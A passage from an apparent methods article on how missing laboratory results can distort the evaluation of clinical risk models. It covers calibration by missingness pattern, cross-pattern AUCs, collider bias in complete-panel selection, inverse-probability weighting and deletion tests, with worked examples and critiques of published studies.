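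The colorectal data could not support such a strict margin. In example B, the difference is almost exactly zero, but with 94 cases its interval is about ±0.035. An evaluator who had chosen a margin of 0.05 could claim equivalence. With a margin of 0.02, the result would be inconclusive, and showing equivalence within 0.005 would take nearly 5,000 cases.

However, a narrower interval would not reveal the shortcut in example B. The model there relies on the pattern of missing tests, but the two AUCs are equivalent because two effects cancel out. Including more patients would reduce the sampling error without separating those effects.

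### Calibration within each pattern

The AUC depends only on how a model ranks patients, so it does not measure calibration, which is how closely the predicted risks match the observed ones. Missing results can worsen calibration without changing the AUC much.

*Accommodating heterogeneous missing data patterns for prostate cancer risk prediction* (2021) compared six ways of handling missing risk factors. All six had equivalent AUCs on patients from outside the development data, 32% of whom had prostate cancer. On average, the method with missingness indicators overestimated these patients' risk by 4.2 percentage points, and the one that filled in missing values underestimated it by 12.4 points. Because the AUCs were equivalent, the researchers used calibration to choose the method for their online risk calculator.

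An average over all patients can also hide errors in opposite directions. Suppose 10,000 patients include 200 cases, and complete panels are as common as in examples A and B:

| Panel | Cases | Non-cases | Observed risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 124 | 9,212 | 1.3% |
| Incomplete | 76 | 588 | 11.4% |
| All | 200 | 9,800 | 2.0% |

A model that predicts 2% for everyone is right on average, but it overestimates the risk for patients with complete panels by about half and predicts less than a fifth of the actual risk for patients with missing results. A model that adds too much risk for missing results would make the opposite errors.

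For each pattern, the evaluator should therefore report the average predicted risk, the observed risk and the calibration slope. A slope of 1 is ideal, a slope below 1 means the predictions are too extreme, and a slope of 0 means they are unrelated to the outcome. A low slope can show that a high AUC comes from overfitting. In *Prediction Modeling from an EHR-Derived Allostatic Load Index with Informatively Missing Biomarkers*, separate models for each pattern had the highest AUC of the methods tested on the full sample. In cross-validation, which tests a model on patients left out of its training, they had the lowest AUC and a slope of about 0. *Imputation and Missing Indicators for handling missing data* (2022) found a milder form of this problem in one simulation scenario, where combining missingness indicators with regression imputation raised the AUC but the slope fell slightly below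 1.

Another option is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted risk and the outcome (1 for a case, 0 for a non-case). Sudjianto and Liu point out that, unlike the AUC, the overall Brier score is the average of the scores within the groups, weighted by the number of patients. An evaluator can therefore see exactly how much each pattern contributes. The scores are not directly comparable between patterns, though, because they depend on how common the disease is. Predicting the observed risk for everyone in the table above would give a Brier score of 0.013 for complete panels and 0.101 for incomplete ones.

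Good calibration within every pattern does not rule out a shortcut. A model that gives 1.3% to everyone with a complete panel and 11.4% to everyone else is perfectly calibrated in both groups, although it uses only the pattern. Its AUC is 0.66. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025) explains that the best possible model that receives a patient's group, such as their ethnic group, is calibrated in each group, but its accuracy usually still differs between groups. For missingness patterns, this means that different AUCs do not prove a fault, but poor calibration in one pattern does show that the model could do better there.

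Estimates for rare patterns are again imprecise. With 36 cases among patients with missing results, chance could make the observed risk about a third too high or too low. *A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance* (2026) suggests checking whether the findings hold as the smallest groups are left out. If predictions for one pattern need correcting, *Pattern-Calibrated Multimodal Prediction under Blockwise Missingness* (2026) offers a method that starts with predictions learned from patients across several patterns. It then adjusts them using only patients with that pattern, with a penalty that limits the adjustment when there are few such patients.

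### Reporting the cross-pattern AUCs

The simplest improvement to the complete-panel check is to report all the AUCs in the formula, with the share of pairs for each. In example B, this would show that the model ranks incomplete cases above complete non-cases with probability 0.80, although its AUC among patients with missing results is only 0.60. That difference is a clear reason to investigate. The calculation needs only the scores, outcomes and patterns that the evaluator already has. Kallus and Zhou note that DeLong's method also provides intervals for cross-group AUCs.

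The full table becomes unwieldy with many patterns. The 16 patterns in the allostatic load study would give 256 AUCs. *An Empirical Characterization of Fair Machine Learning For Clinical Risk Prediction* (2020) uses a shorter version with two figures per group, which would give 32 figures for 16 patterns. One is the probability that a randomly chosen case from the group scores above a randomly chosen non-case from all other groups. The other is the probability that a randomly chosen non-case from the group scores below a randomly chosen case from all other groups.

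Estimating each AUC reliably also takes enough patients. *Toward AI epidemiology* plans for about 500 interactions in its main comparison, which leaves about 18 in each of its 27 subgroups, so it treats the subgroup results as exploratory. *The calibrated model-based concordance improved assessment of discriminative ability in patient clusters* proposes an alternative measure that generally had smaller errors than the usual c-statistic in small groups.

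If an evaluator combines the within-pattern AUCs into one figure, the choice of weights can change the result substantially. Van Klaveren, Steyerberg and colleagues (2014), in *Assessing discriminative ability of risk models in clustered data*, studied 2,081 brain injury patients at 35 European hospitals. The average within-hospital figure was 0.75 when every hospital counted equally and 0.84 when hospitals with more precise estimates counted for more. Weighting by the number of pairs fits the formula above, because it gives the share of all same-pattern pairs that the model ranks correctly.

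Van Klaveren and colleagues argue that accuracy within a hospital matters most when doctors use a model to choose between patients at the same hospital. The same reasoning applies to missingness patterns. If a clinic runs the same tests on everyone, only the AUC within that pattern matters. If a health system ranks everyone on its records to decide whom to invite for cancer screening, it compares patients with different patterns, so the cross-pattern AUCs matter too.

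Cross-pattern AUCs are still ambiguous if patients with missing results are sicker. Their age and available results may indicate higher risk, so even a model that ignores the pattern would give them higher scores. Likewise, the model in the Framingham example may have ranked men higher simply because they have more heart disease. Kallus and Zhou also show that the two cross-group AUCs can differ when the groups have the same average score but one group's scores are more spread out.

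A model can produce an extreme value even when it weights missing results correctly. In the table of 10,000 patients, the odds of disease are almost ten times as high with missing results as without. If the scores follow the bell curves of example A, the model that best uses all the information would add a bonus of about three standard deviations for missing results, roughly twice the bonus in the example. It would rank incomplete cases above complete non-cases more than 99% of the time, but complete cases above incomplete non-cases only about 5% of the time. Its overall AUC would be 0.78. The 0.32 in example A therefore doesn't show that the model gives too much weight to missing results in these data.

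The recorded outcome may also depend on whether a patient was tested. Chang, Sjoding and Wiens (2022), in *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting*, note that many researchers label patients as healthy if they never had the test that would have revealed the disease. Some of these patients have the disease. If those undiagnosed patients also lack other results, patients with missing results will look healthier than they are, and a model that gives them low scores will have higher cross-pattern AUCs than it would if the labels were correct.

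## Why patients with complete panels differ from the rest

Patients who have every test are not a random sample of all patients, so keeping only complete panels can change the case mix as well as the missingness pattern. Case mix is the make-up of a patient group, including how ill its members are and how easy it is to tell cases from non-cases. It affects the AUC of any model, even one that ignores which results are missing.

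### Three routes to a full panel

A patient may have a complete panel for at least three reasons. Doctors order more tests for people who are severely ill. A routine check-up may include a standard set of tests even for people who feel well. Many hospitals also use order sets, fixed lists of tests that a doctor can order with one click, for example for every new patient on a ward.

Doctors order complete panels both for severely ill patients and for routine check-ups, so patients with complete panels can be sicker or healthier than the rest. When doctors use order sets, which are predefined groups of tests, completeness depends more on the ward or hospital than on the patient.

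Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues (2014), in *Hidden in plain sight*, measured the effect of illness on how often patients have laboratory results. They studied 10,000 patients who had an anaesthetic at three New York hospitals, and counted the days with a laboratory result in the year before. They measured illness by the anaesthetist's rating, from 1 for a healthy patient to 4 for a disease that constantly threatens life. Most other severity scores rely on the electronic record, so a patient with a sparse record can look healthier than they are. An anaesthetist also examines the patient and can draw on relatives and outside records.

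Patients in class 4 had 5.05 times as many days with results as patients in class 1 (95% confidence interval 4.41 to 5.77). The ratio is adjusted for age, sex, diagnosis, procedure, type of admission and whether the case was an emergency.

The unadjusted averages were 9.4 and 2.9 days, a ratio of only 3.2. One likely reason is that many of the healthier patients were pregnant. Patients with a diagnosis related to pregnancy or childbirth averaged 6.3 days with results, compared with 3.3 for patients with tumours. Routine care can therefore produce full records for people who are mostly well. Inpatients also averaged more days than outpatients, 7.2 compared with 2.1.

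A count of days is only a rough guide to completeness, because one blood sample can provide a full panel. All the patients had also needed an anaesthetic, so they don't represent everyone on a family doctor's list.

Weber, Adams and colleagues (2017) studied the effects of selecting patients with complete records in *Biases introduced by filtering electronic health records for patients with "complete data"*. They defined 16 filters, each of which checks whether a record contains a certain type of data, such as laboratory tests. They applied all 65,536 combinations of these filters to the records of 12 million patients in seven health systems.

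Patients who had one type of data tended to have others too. Only 35.0% of all patients had a recorded diagnosis, but 90.9% of those with at least one medication did. A filter for one type of data therefore also selects patients who have more of the others.

Weber and colleagues also applied the filters to insurance claims for 7 million people. Most filters selected people who were older and more likely to be female. The filters could also exclude many people whose data were complete. Someone who needed little care has a short record, which a filter can wrongly exclude as incomplete.

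The 18-marker rule in the cancer study by Singh and colleagues is a filter of this kind, so even the "all patients" group in their check was a selected sample.

### How selection can create or hide an association

Suppose doctors order a full panel if a patient is anaemic or if they suspect cancer. A diagram of this has two arrows pointing at the panel:

anaemia → full panel ← suspicion of cancer ← cancer

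Statisticians call a variable with two causes, such as having a full panel, a collider. Selecting patients on a collider changes the association between its causes. If a patient has a full panel but no anaemia, the doctor must have had another reason to order it, often a suspicion of cancer. Among patients with full panels, the absence of anaemia therefore becomes a sign of cancer. This counteracts the real association, in which cancer makes anaemia more likely.

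In an invented example, every patient has a blood count, and doctors also order a metabolic panel for some. A model predicts cancer only from whether the blood count shows anaemia. Its inputs include neither the panel's results nor whether the panel is missing, so it cannot rely on which tests are missing. Of the 1,000 patients with cancer, 40% are anaemic, compared with 10% of the 10,000 without cancer. The model's AUC is 0.65.

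At a referral clinic, doctors order the full panel for 80% of anaemic patients. They order it for 60% of patients with cancer but no anaemia, because of other worrying symptoms, and for 10% of everyone else.

At a check-up clinic, half of the people without cancer have a full panel, whether or not they are anaemic. Among people with cancer, 90% of those with anaemia have a full panel, compared with only 30% of those without anaemia, whose disease is often at an earlier stage.

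| Patients in the evaluation | Anaemic, among those with cancer | Anaemic, among those without cancer | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 40% | 10% | 0.65 |
| Full panels at the referral clinic | 47% | 47% | 0.50 |
| Full panels at the check-up clinic | 67% | 10% | 0.78 |

The same model's accuracy would disappear at the referral clinic and rise at the check-up clinic only because the two clinics order tests for different reasons. An evaluator who saw the drop might blame a shortcut, while one who saw the rise would find it reassuring.

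Selection can also create an association where there was none. If 10% of people were anaemic whether or not they had cancer, the model's AUC among all patients would be 0.50. But with the referral clinic's ordering habits, 13% of the patients with full panels who had cancer would be anaemic, compared with 47% of those who didn't. The AUC among patients with full panels would be 0.33, as if anaemia protected against cancer.

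A formula shows how strong the effect is. The odds ratio compares the odds of anaemia in people with and without cancer. Here it is (40/60) ÷ (10/90) = 6. Let s be the share of a group that has a full panel, with a first subscript of 1 for anaemia and a second subscript of 1 for cancer. Then:

odds ratio among full panels = odds ratio among everyone × (s₁₁ × s₀₀) / (s₁₀ × s₀₁)

At the referral clinic, the last factor is (0.8 × 0.1) / (0.8 × 0.6), or 1/6, which cancels the original odds ratio of 6. At the check-up clinic, the factor is 3. The factor is 1 if anaemia multiplies the chance of a full panel by the same amount in people with and without cancer. Even then, the AUC can change, because anaemia may be more or less common among the selected patients.

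### When accuracy is higher with less data

A model's accuracy can differ between patients with more and fewer missing tests because the model relies on which tests are missing, because the case mix differs, because useful values are lost, or by chance. Losing useful values should normally make a model less accurate, so if accuracy is higher in patients with more missing tests, at least one of the other explanations must apply.

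Spielvogel, Kersting and colleagues (2026) report a result of this kind in *Screening for patients at risk for cardiac amyloidosis via electronic health records*. In cardiac amyloidosis, misfolded proteins build up in the heart muscle. Their model, Amylo-Detect, predicts whether a bone scan will show signs of the disease. It is a logistic regression with 11 inputs, including age, carpal tunnel syndrome, measurements from a heart ultrasound and three blood markers.

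Patients lacked six of the 11 inputs on average. The researchers filled the gaps with values from the ten most similar patients in the training data. They left out missingness indicators because gaps may reflect local workflow and referral habits rather than the disease.

The AUC was 0.94 (95% confidence interval 0.92 to 0.96) for patients who lacked more than six inputs and 0.91 (0.89 to 0.93) for those who lacked fewer. The difference was statistically significant (p < 0.05), and Spielvogel and colleagues took it as a sign that the model is robust to missing values.

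Case mix could explain the difference. The 11,616 patients in Vienna had bone scans for many reasons. Doctors suspected amyloidosis in 11% of the patients in the development data and 24% of those in the later validation data. A doctor who suspects the disease will probably order a heart ultrasound and heart-related blood tests. The group with fewer missing results would then include many people with other heart conditions, which can look like amyloidosis. People scanned for unrelated reasons would have more missing results and be easier to rule out. The comparison does not include the number of cases or the reasons for referral in each group, which would help to test this explanation.

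The model could also be using the pattern of missing inputs as a shortcut, even among patients with more than six gaps, because they can still differ in which inputs they lack. Whether the doctor had requested the scan because of suspected amyloidosis predicted the outcome on its own, with an AUC of 0.84 to 0.86 in the three sets of patients.

The validation in Essen, Germany, provides some evidence that the model does not rely on which blood tests are missing. The researchers there collected only the six most important inputs, so all 1,521 patients lacked the other five, including all three blood markers. The AUC was 0.91, the same as in the later Vienna data. The missing blood tests were the same for everyone, so they cannot have contributed to this result. Missing ultrasound measurements could still have contributed. The disease was also more than twice as common in Essen (9.5% of patients,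 compared with 4.1% in Vienna).

A much larger study shows how age can produce a similar pattern. Virdee, Patnick and colleagues (2022), in *Full Blood Count Trends for Colorectal Cancer Detection in Primary Care*, used changes in repeated blood counts to predict colorectal cancer two years ahead. They tested their models on 312,444 men and 462,900 women in the UK and were surprised to find that the AUC fell as the number of blood counts per patient increased.

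Virdee and colleagues suggested that this might be because older people, who are more likely to have other illnesses, have more blood counts. Age also affects the AUC directly. Men who developed cancer were on average 11 years older than the other men, so age alone separates many cases from non-cases in a group of mixed ages, but it helps much less when nearly everyone is old. When the researchers looked only at men aged 70 to 89, the AUC rose with the number of blood counts, as they had first expected. The confidence intervals were wide, so this reversal is only suggestive.

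### When sensitivity changes but the AUC does not

Some studies measure accuracy at a fixed cut-off, above which the model flags a patient as high-risk. Sensitivity is the share of cases that the model flags, and specificity is the share of non-cases that it does not flag.

*Machine learning models for predicting hepatocellular carcinoma development* (Kuaaroon, Tiyarattanachai and colleagues, 2025) tested a gradient boosting model that predicted liver cancer within six months in people with chronic hepatitis B. The test used 564 clinic visits by 162 patients at a second Thai hospital. The model had eight inputs. Age, sex, cirrhosis and fatty liver were always available, but any of the other four, all blood tests, could be missing.

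| Blood tests that could be missing | Sensitivity (95% interval) | AUC (95% interval) | Specificity (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.833 (0.535–1.000) | 0.655 (0.458–0.851) | 0.476 (0.263–0.690) |
| Up to one | 0.720 (0.544–0.896) | 0.695 (0.594–0.795) | 0.670 (0.580–0.759) |
| Up to two | 0.698 (0.560–0.835) | 0.664 (0.586–0.742) | 0.631 (0.559–0.702) |
| Up to three | 0.647 (0.533–0.761) | 0.624 (0.562–0.687) | 0.602 (0.551–0.652) |
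| Up to four (all visits) | 0.634 (0.522–0.746) | 0.646 (0.585–0.706) | 0.657 (0.615–0.699) |

Kuaaroon and colleagues concluded that the model performs better with fewer missing inputs. Sensitivity was higher for complete records than for all visits, which supports this, but specificity was lower and the AUC was almost the same. With complete records, the model was therefore flagging a larger share of patients both with and without cancer.

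The counts behind these percentages can be calculated from the widths of the intervals. Among visits with complete records, the model flagged 5 of the 6 that preceded a cancer diagnosis and 11 of the other 21, or 59% in total. Among all visits, it flagged 45 of the 71 that preceded a diagnosis and 169 of the other 493, or 38% in total.

The model evidently gave higher scores to patients with complete records. These patients may have been sicker, with more abnormal results (a case-mix effect). The model may also have learned to give lower scores when tests were missing. Both explanations are consistent with these figures.

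Chance could also explain the change in sensitivity. Of all random samples of six from the 71 cancer visits, about 28% would include at least five that the model flagged. Loss of information may also have contributed, but the AUCs show no evidence of it.

### When accuracy hardly changes

In *An interpretable XGBoost model for contrast-associated acute kidney injury*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) predicted kidney injury after coronary angiography, an X-ray of the heart's arteries that uses an injected dye. They developed the model on 2,677 patients in Dali, China, and tested it on 1,539 in Baoshan. The model has eight inputs and replaces missing values with the median.

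All eight inputs were available for 1,186 patients in Dali (44.3%) and 252 in Baoshan (16.4%). HbA1c, a measure of long-term blood sugar, was the input most often missing, and 82.6% of patients in Baoshan lacked it.

| Hospital | AUC for all patients (95% interval) | AUC for patients with all eight inputs (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Dali | 0.876 (0.853–0.897) | 0.871 (0.836–0.905) |
| Baoshan | 0.819 (0.786–0.851) | 0.805 (0.732–0.875) |

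The changes are small, but the interval for complete records in Baoshan is wide enough to include a substantial fall. The comparison is also a complete-panel check only if the researchers left the model unchanged. A model retrained on complete records would have no missing results in its training data, so its accuracy would not show how the original model uses missing results.

The researchers' simpler models are more informative. In Baoshan, the AUC was 0.821 for a model without HbA1c and the same for one that also left out fibrinogen (a clotting protein) and uric acid. A model with only age, two markers of kidney function and the percentage of lymphocytes, a type of white blood cell, had an AUC of 0.832 (0.799 to 0.862). So neither the values of the omitted tests nor the fact that some were missing was necessary for the accuracy in Baoshan.

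Whether a patient had an HbA1c result was only weakly related to the outcome. In Baoshan, 20.9% of patients with a result developed kidney injury, compared with 14.7% of those without one. A model that used only the presence of the test would have an AUC of about 0.53, based on these figures. Together, the results make it unlikely that the original model relies heavily on whether HbA1c was measured. It may still use this information to some extent, even though a retrained model does not need it.

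Case mix changed, although the AUC hardly did. The 252 patients in Baoshan with complete records had 1.375 times as many cases of kidney injury as the model predicted (95% confidence interval 1.021 to 1.813), compared with 1.059 times for all patients. Patients with complete records therefore had a higher risk than would be expected from their measured values. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their complete-record group is too small to determine whether the missing values were informative.

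Chance is an even bigger problem in *A multimodal deep learning model for predicting impending rupture* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026). The model uses CT scans, blood pressure and five blood tests to predict whether an abdominal aortic aneurysm, a bulge in the body's main artery, is about to rupture. The researchers tested it on 30 patients from the development period and 33 from the following year. In each set, 19 patients had complete data. The AUC for these patients was 0.864 in the first set and 0.857 in the second, compared with 0.898 and 0.880 for all patients.

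The results in patients with complete data are compatible with a large shortcut, a large loss of information or neither, so they do not establish Cheng and colleagues' conclusion that the model does not depend on filled-in values. Hanley and McNeil's formula gives each AUC in these patients a margin of error of about ±0.17. In the second set, 12 patients with an impending rupture and seven stable patients form only 84 pairs. Each stable patient is in 12 of those pairs and could therefore change the AUC by up to 0.14. The CT scans may also have kept accuracy high regardless of what the model learned from the blood tests.

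The final comparison has many more patients but does not separate them by completeness. In *Clinical Context Is More Important than Data Quantity*, Sim, Cho and colleagues (2025) tested VC-MAES, the early warning score described earlier, on 24,359 hospital stays in South Korea. They split the patients by the Charlson Comorbidity Index, a score based on long-term illnesses.

| Comorbidity | Stays | Died, had a cardiac arrest or moved unexpectedly to intensive care | Creatinine missing | AUC |
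|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 12,139 | 4.8% | 13.9% | 0.86 |
| Moderate or low | 12,220 | 1.0% | 26.5% | 0.85 |

Sim and colleagues argue that the model stayed accurate because missing results reflect doctors' judgement. The similar AUCs are compatible with this explanation but don't test it. Both groups had many missing results, and in both, patients who deteriorated had fewer missing results than those who didn't. A model that relied heavily on which tests were missing could therefore perform equally well in both groups, but so could a model that relied on vital signs, which every patient had.

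Chance is a smaller concern here, though the group with less comorbidity had only about 120 events, so the margin of error is roughly ±0.04. Case mix clearly differed and could have offset other effects. Three of the five researchers work for the company AITRICS, and the model is proprietary, which makes independent checks harder.

### Outcome rates by completeness

The simplest way to look for a change in case mix is to report how common the outcome is among patients with and without complete records. Three of these studies contain enough information to calculate it:

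| Study and test group | Outcome rate with complete records | Outcome rate with gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Kuaaroon and colleagues | 6 of 27 visits (22%) | 65 of 537 visits (12%) |
| Zhao and colleagues, Baoshan | 50 of 252 patients (20%) | 193 of 1,287 patients (15%) |
| Cheng and colleagues, first set | 11 of 19 patients (58%) | 4 of 11 patients (36%) |
| Cheng and colleagues, second set | 12 of 19 patients (63%) | 2 of 14 patients (14%) |

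In all four groups, the outcome was more common among patients with complete records. The groups are small, so some of these differences could be due to chance. That is less likely for the last group (p = 0.01 by Fisher's exact test, which suits small tables). A model whose only input was whether a patient's record was complete would have an AUC of 0.74 in that group.

Cheng and colleagues found no significant association between missing values and the outcome in their development data. Testing each input separately can miss a pattern that appears when all the missing values are considered together. The pattern may also have changed by the following year. Evaluators should therefore repeat this comparison in every group they test the model on.

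Outcome rates don't fully describe the case mix. Two groups can have the same rate even if one consists of patients with early cancer and healthy people, and the other of patients with advanced cancer and patients with similar-looking diseases. A useful table would also include age, sex, setting, severity, the reason for testing and the average predicted risk.

### Matching and weighting

An evaluator who finds differences can try to remove them by matching. To compare AUCs, the evaluator pairs each case who has a complete panel with a case of similar age, setting and severity who is missing some tests, and does the same for the non-cases. If the matches are close, any remaining difference in AUC between the two matched groups cannot come from the matched traits.

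Matching cases with non-cases does not make patients with complete data similar to those with missing data. Cheng and colleagues matched patients with impending ruptures to stable patients by age, sex and aneurysm diameter so that these traits could not explain the model's accuracy.

Matching discards every patient without a counterpart. For instance, if all patients in intensive care have complete panels, there are no comparable patients with missing tests to match them with.

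Weighting keeps all the patients with complete panels but counts some more than others, so that together they resemble the full group. The evaluator proceeds as follows:

1. Estimate each patient's probability of having a complete panel from age, setting, severity and the outcome.
2. Give each patient with a complete panel a weight of 1 divided by that probability.
3. Recalculate the AUC, counting each pair of a case and a non-case by the product of their two weights.

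At the invented referral clinic, anaemic patients had an 80% chance of a full panel, so each one with a full panel gets a weight of 1.25. Those with cancer but no anaemia get 1.67, and those with neither get 10. The 900 patients with neither condition who have full panels then represent all 9,000 of them. Weighting raises the AUC from 0.50 to 0.65, the correct value for the full group.

The correction works here because doctors' decisions to order tests depended only on anaemia and cancer, and the weights include both. If the evaluator weights only by anaemia, the AUC remains 0.50 because the weights leave out the suspicion of cancer that prompted many of the tests.

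Large weights also make the result less precise. The 1,700 patients at the referral clinic who have full panels but no cancer would provide only about as much information as 1,100 equally weighted patients. Weighting also cannot account for any kind of patient who never has a full panel.

The choice of severity measure matters for both methods. The Charlson index usually comes from recorded diagnoses, so a patient with few visits may score low because data are missing. Rusanov and colleagues used the anaesthetist's rating to avoid this problem. Evaluators could also use a triage category or a rating that staff record for every patient on arrival.

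A simpler option is to repeat the check separately for inpatients and outpatients, or for different age groups, as Virdee and colleagues did. However, if the model uses missing tests to predict a patient's setting, it may pass every separate check and still rely on this shortcut when it ranks all patients together, because knowing the setting doesn't help to rank patients who share it.

Evaluators can also select patients without requiring a full panel. *Constructing Epidemiologic Cohorts from Electronic Health Record Data* warns that selecting for complete data tends to favour less healthy people. It suggests including only patients who receive primary care from the organisation that keeps the records. This should reduce gaps caused by care elsewhere, but it leaves those caused by doctors' decisions about which tests to order.

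Even perfect weights would remove only the effect of case mix. Patients with complete panels would still have more measured values than the others, so a change in the AUC could come from a shortcut, the extra information, or both.

### When the reason for testing is unknown

Matching and weighting can adjust only for recorded differences between patients. Suppose two 70-year-old women at the same clinic have complete panels and similar blood counts. One was tested because her doctor noticed that she had lost weight, the other as part of her annual check-up. If the record contains neither reason, the evaluator will give both women the same statistical weight, although their cancer risks are very different.

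The UK database that Virdee and colleagues used does not record why blood counts were done. They point out that a patient with many counts but no colorectal cancer may have another disease that affects the blood. Adjusting for age cannot identify such patients, and the researchers planned to obtain data on other illnesses.

An evaluator who doesn't know why data are missing may not know in which direction the selection distorts the result. *From Manual Search to Artificial Intelligence* reports this problem in a study of care for chronic hives, where 29.7% of diagnosed patients had no relevant prescription on record. Some may have gone untreated, and others may have received treatment that nobody documented. The researchers could not tell these groups apart without outside prescribing data, so they could not determine the direction of the bias.

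Reading the full notes for a sample of patients may recover some of the reasons. In *Bias Associated with Mining Electronic Health Records*, Hripcsak, Knirsch and colleagues (2011) compared the results of a pneumonia study with a reliable reference standard. Through manual review, they found errors in how they had selected and described the patients. Narrowing the group brought the results closer to the reference, but they cautioned that a much narrower group might have its own biases, which would be hard to estimate.

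## Tests that change or remove the missingness pattern

Patients with complete panels are different people from patients with missing results, so case mix can always explain part of any difference between the two groups. An evaluator can avoid this by comparing the model's output on each patient's record with its output on a copy that lacks some of the results. The patient's age, illness and reason for testing stay the same, and only the missingness pattern changes. Other evaluations remove the pattern from the training data, or use patients whose laboratory tests did not depend on a doctor's decision.

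### The deletion test

The deletion test uses patients with complete panels. The evaluator scores their records with the model, deletes some of the results, and scores the records again. Comparing the scores shows how the existing model responds when the missingness pattern changes. An order-only model can't show this, because it only tests whether the pattern could help predict the outcome.

A patient's score may change even if the model ignores the pattern, because the model now has less information. The average score is more informative. The reason is the distinction that *Prediction with Missing Data* (Catoire, Genuer and Proust-Lima, 2026) makes between the risk given the measured values alone, P(Y = 1 | X_obs), and the risk given those values and the missingness pattern, P(Y = 1 | X_obs, R).

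One example is predicting severe brain injury from whether a patient takes blood thinners. If the medication is unknown, a model could predict either the overall risk of brain injury or the risk among patients whose medication is unknown. The second risk is higher because someone with a brain injury may be unable to tell staff which medicines they take.

For a model that estimates the first kind of risk correctly in the patients being tested, random deletion leaves the average unchanged:

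E[P(Y = 1 | X_obs)] = P(Y = 1)

Here X_obs is the set of values that remain after deletion, and E is the average over patients. Deleting a result merges patients into larger groups, but the average of the groups' risks, weighted by group size, still equals the overall risk.

Suppose 1,000 patients have complete panels:

| Albumin | Patients | Patients with the disease | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 200 | 20 | 10% |
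| Normal | 800 | 16 | 2% |
| All | 1,000 | 36 | 3.6% |

Two hypothetical models both predict a 10% risk of disease when albumin is low and a 2% risk when it is normal. They differ only when albumin is missing. The model that uses only albumin values then predicts 3.6%, the overall risk in this group. The model that also uses whether albumin is missing predicts 12%, because 12% of the patients without an albumin result in its training data had the disease.

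The evaluator deletes albumin for a random half of the patients, 100 with low results and 400 with normal results. In the values-only model, scores fall by 6.4 percentage points for the patients with low results and rise by 1.6 points for those with normal results, so the average score stays the same. In the model that uses missingness, all 500 scores rise to 12%.

| | Values-only model | Gap-using model |
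|---|---|---|
| Average predicted risk before deletion | 3.6% | 3.6% |
| Average predicted risk after deletion | 3.6% | 7.8% |
| Brier score before deletion | 0.0337 | 0.0337 |
| Brier score after deletion | 0.0342 | 0.0377 |

Deleting values worsens the Brier score for both models, because both lose information. A fall in accuracy is therefore weaker evidence of a shortcut than a shift in the average. *Communication-constrained multiagent risk estimation* (2026) uses the Brier score this way in a simulation of adults with sore throats. It scores the same simulated patients with about 10% and then about 30% of the values missing in nine of the twelve inputs, under each of the three standard missingness mechanisms. This design measures how much accuracy a method loses, but not how much of the loss comes from misinterpreting the missingness.

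The average predicted risk also has the advantage of not requiring outcomes. The complete-panel check for colorectal cancer had at most 94 cases, but a deletion test could use every complete record, including those of patients whose outcome is still unknown. In the example, chance would move the average change among the 500 altered records by only about 0.3 percentage points, compared with a shift of 8.4 points in the gap-using model.

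### Choosing which results to delete

The evaluator may use facts that stay in the record, such as age, to choose which results to delete, but must not use the deleted values themselves. If the evaluator deleted albumin only from patients with normal results, even the values-only model's average would rise from 3.6% to 4.9%.

The simplest method is to delete each result with the same probability, but this produces missingness patterns that rarely occur in practice. Qian, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *How Deep is your Guess?*, point out that doctors seldom order a laboratory test on its own. An order for electrolytes such as sodium usually includes kidney function tests such as creatinine, and doctors need albumin to interpret calcium. A record with calcium but no albumin, or with sodium but no creatinine, may be unlike anything in the training data.

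The evaluator can create more realistic gaps by copying them from other patients' records. For each complete record, the evaluator picks another patient at random and deletes the results of any tests that patient lacks. Tests from the same panel then go missing together, as they do in ordinary records.

Unlike real patterns, copied patterns have no connection with the recipient's health. Among the participants whom Kudamala and colleagues studied, albumin was missing for 32.1% of those who developed walking difficulties or similar problems and 51.4% of the others. Predicting these problems only from whether albumin was missing would give an AUC of about 0.60, which would fall to 0.50 after random copying. If a model's average prediction still changes after copying, the model is responding to gaps that no longer carry information about the recipient's health.

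The average score may stay the same even if the model relies on which tests are missing. For example, if a missing albumin result raises the score and a missing C-reactive protein result lowers it, deleting both may leave the average unchanged. The evaluator should therefore delete one test or panel at a time. The equation also holds within any group defined by facts that remain in the record, so it is worth checking the change in average separately for men and women, or for different ages, in case changes with opposite signs cancel out.

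### Other reasons for a shift

The way the software fills in missing values can also shift the average predicted risk. Suppose a logistic regression predicts a risk of 20% for half of a group, who have an albumin of 30 g/L, and 2% for the other half, who have 46 g/L. The average is 11%. The software replaces each missing result with the mean, 38 g/L. On the logarithmic scale, the odds at that value are midway between 1 to 4 and 1 to 49, so they are 1 to 14, a risk of 6.7%. Deleting everyone's albumin would therefore lower the average from 11% to 6.7%, even though the model has learned nothing about missing results.

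This happens because the risk at the average albumin differs from the average risk. It affects any model in which risk does not rise or fall in a straight line. To measure the effect, the evaluator can fill each gap many times with values drawn from similar patients and average the resulting scores. In this example, half of the draws would be 30 and half 46, and the average score would return to 11%.

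Case mix can also cause a shift, because most models learn from all patients, while the deletion test uses only those with complete panels. Suppose the risk is 10% for all patients with low albumin and 2% for all those with normal albumin, but 10% of all patients have low albumin, compared with 20% of those with complete panels. A values-only model trained on all patients would correctly predict 2.8% when albumin is missing. Deleting albumin from all the complete records would lower the average prediction from 3.6% to 2.8%.

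Artificial gaps can also confuse a model because they are unfamiliar. Their arrangement matters even when the amount of missing data stays the same. Zhao, Yuan and colleagues (2026) tested this on 64 public time-series data sets in *The Effect of Missingness-Pattern Mismatch on Method Selection for Time-Series Classification*. They trained three types of classifier on complete series, then cut either scattered gaps or one continuous gap into the series used to choose between them. When the gaps in the final test were arranged differently from those used for the choice, the chosen classifier was on average 1.14 percentage points less accurate than one chosen with the same arrangement as the test (95% confidence interval 0.79 to 1.51). The loss was negligible with 5% of the values missing and reached 2.46 points with 30% missing. The experiment did not examine shortcuts, but it shows that deleting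 the same amount of data in a different arrangement can change an evaluator's conclusion.

Finally, an artificial gap must go through the same software as a real one. *Routine laboratory trajectories encode the onset of organ-level complications in cancer* (2026) measures how much the AUC changes when each of 40 laboratory markers, or each of their 780 pairs, is set to zero throughout a patient's record. This is a reasonable way to rank the markers, but it does not reproduce a real gap, because a separate imputation model normally fills in missing values before the prediction model receives them. To test the response to gaps, the evaluator would delete the results before the imputation model runs.

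### Comparison models

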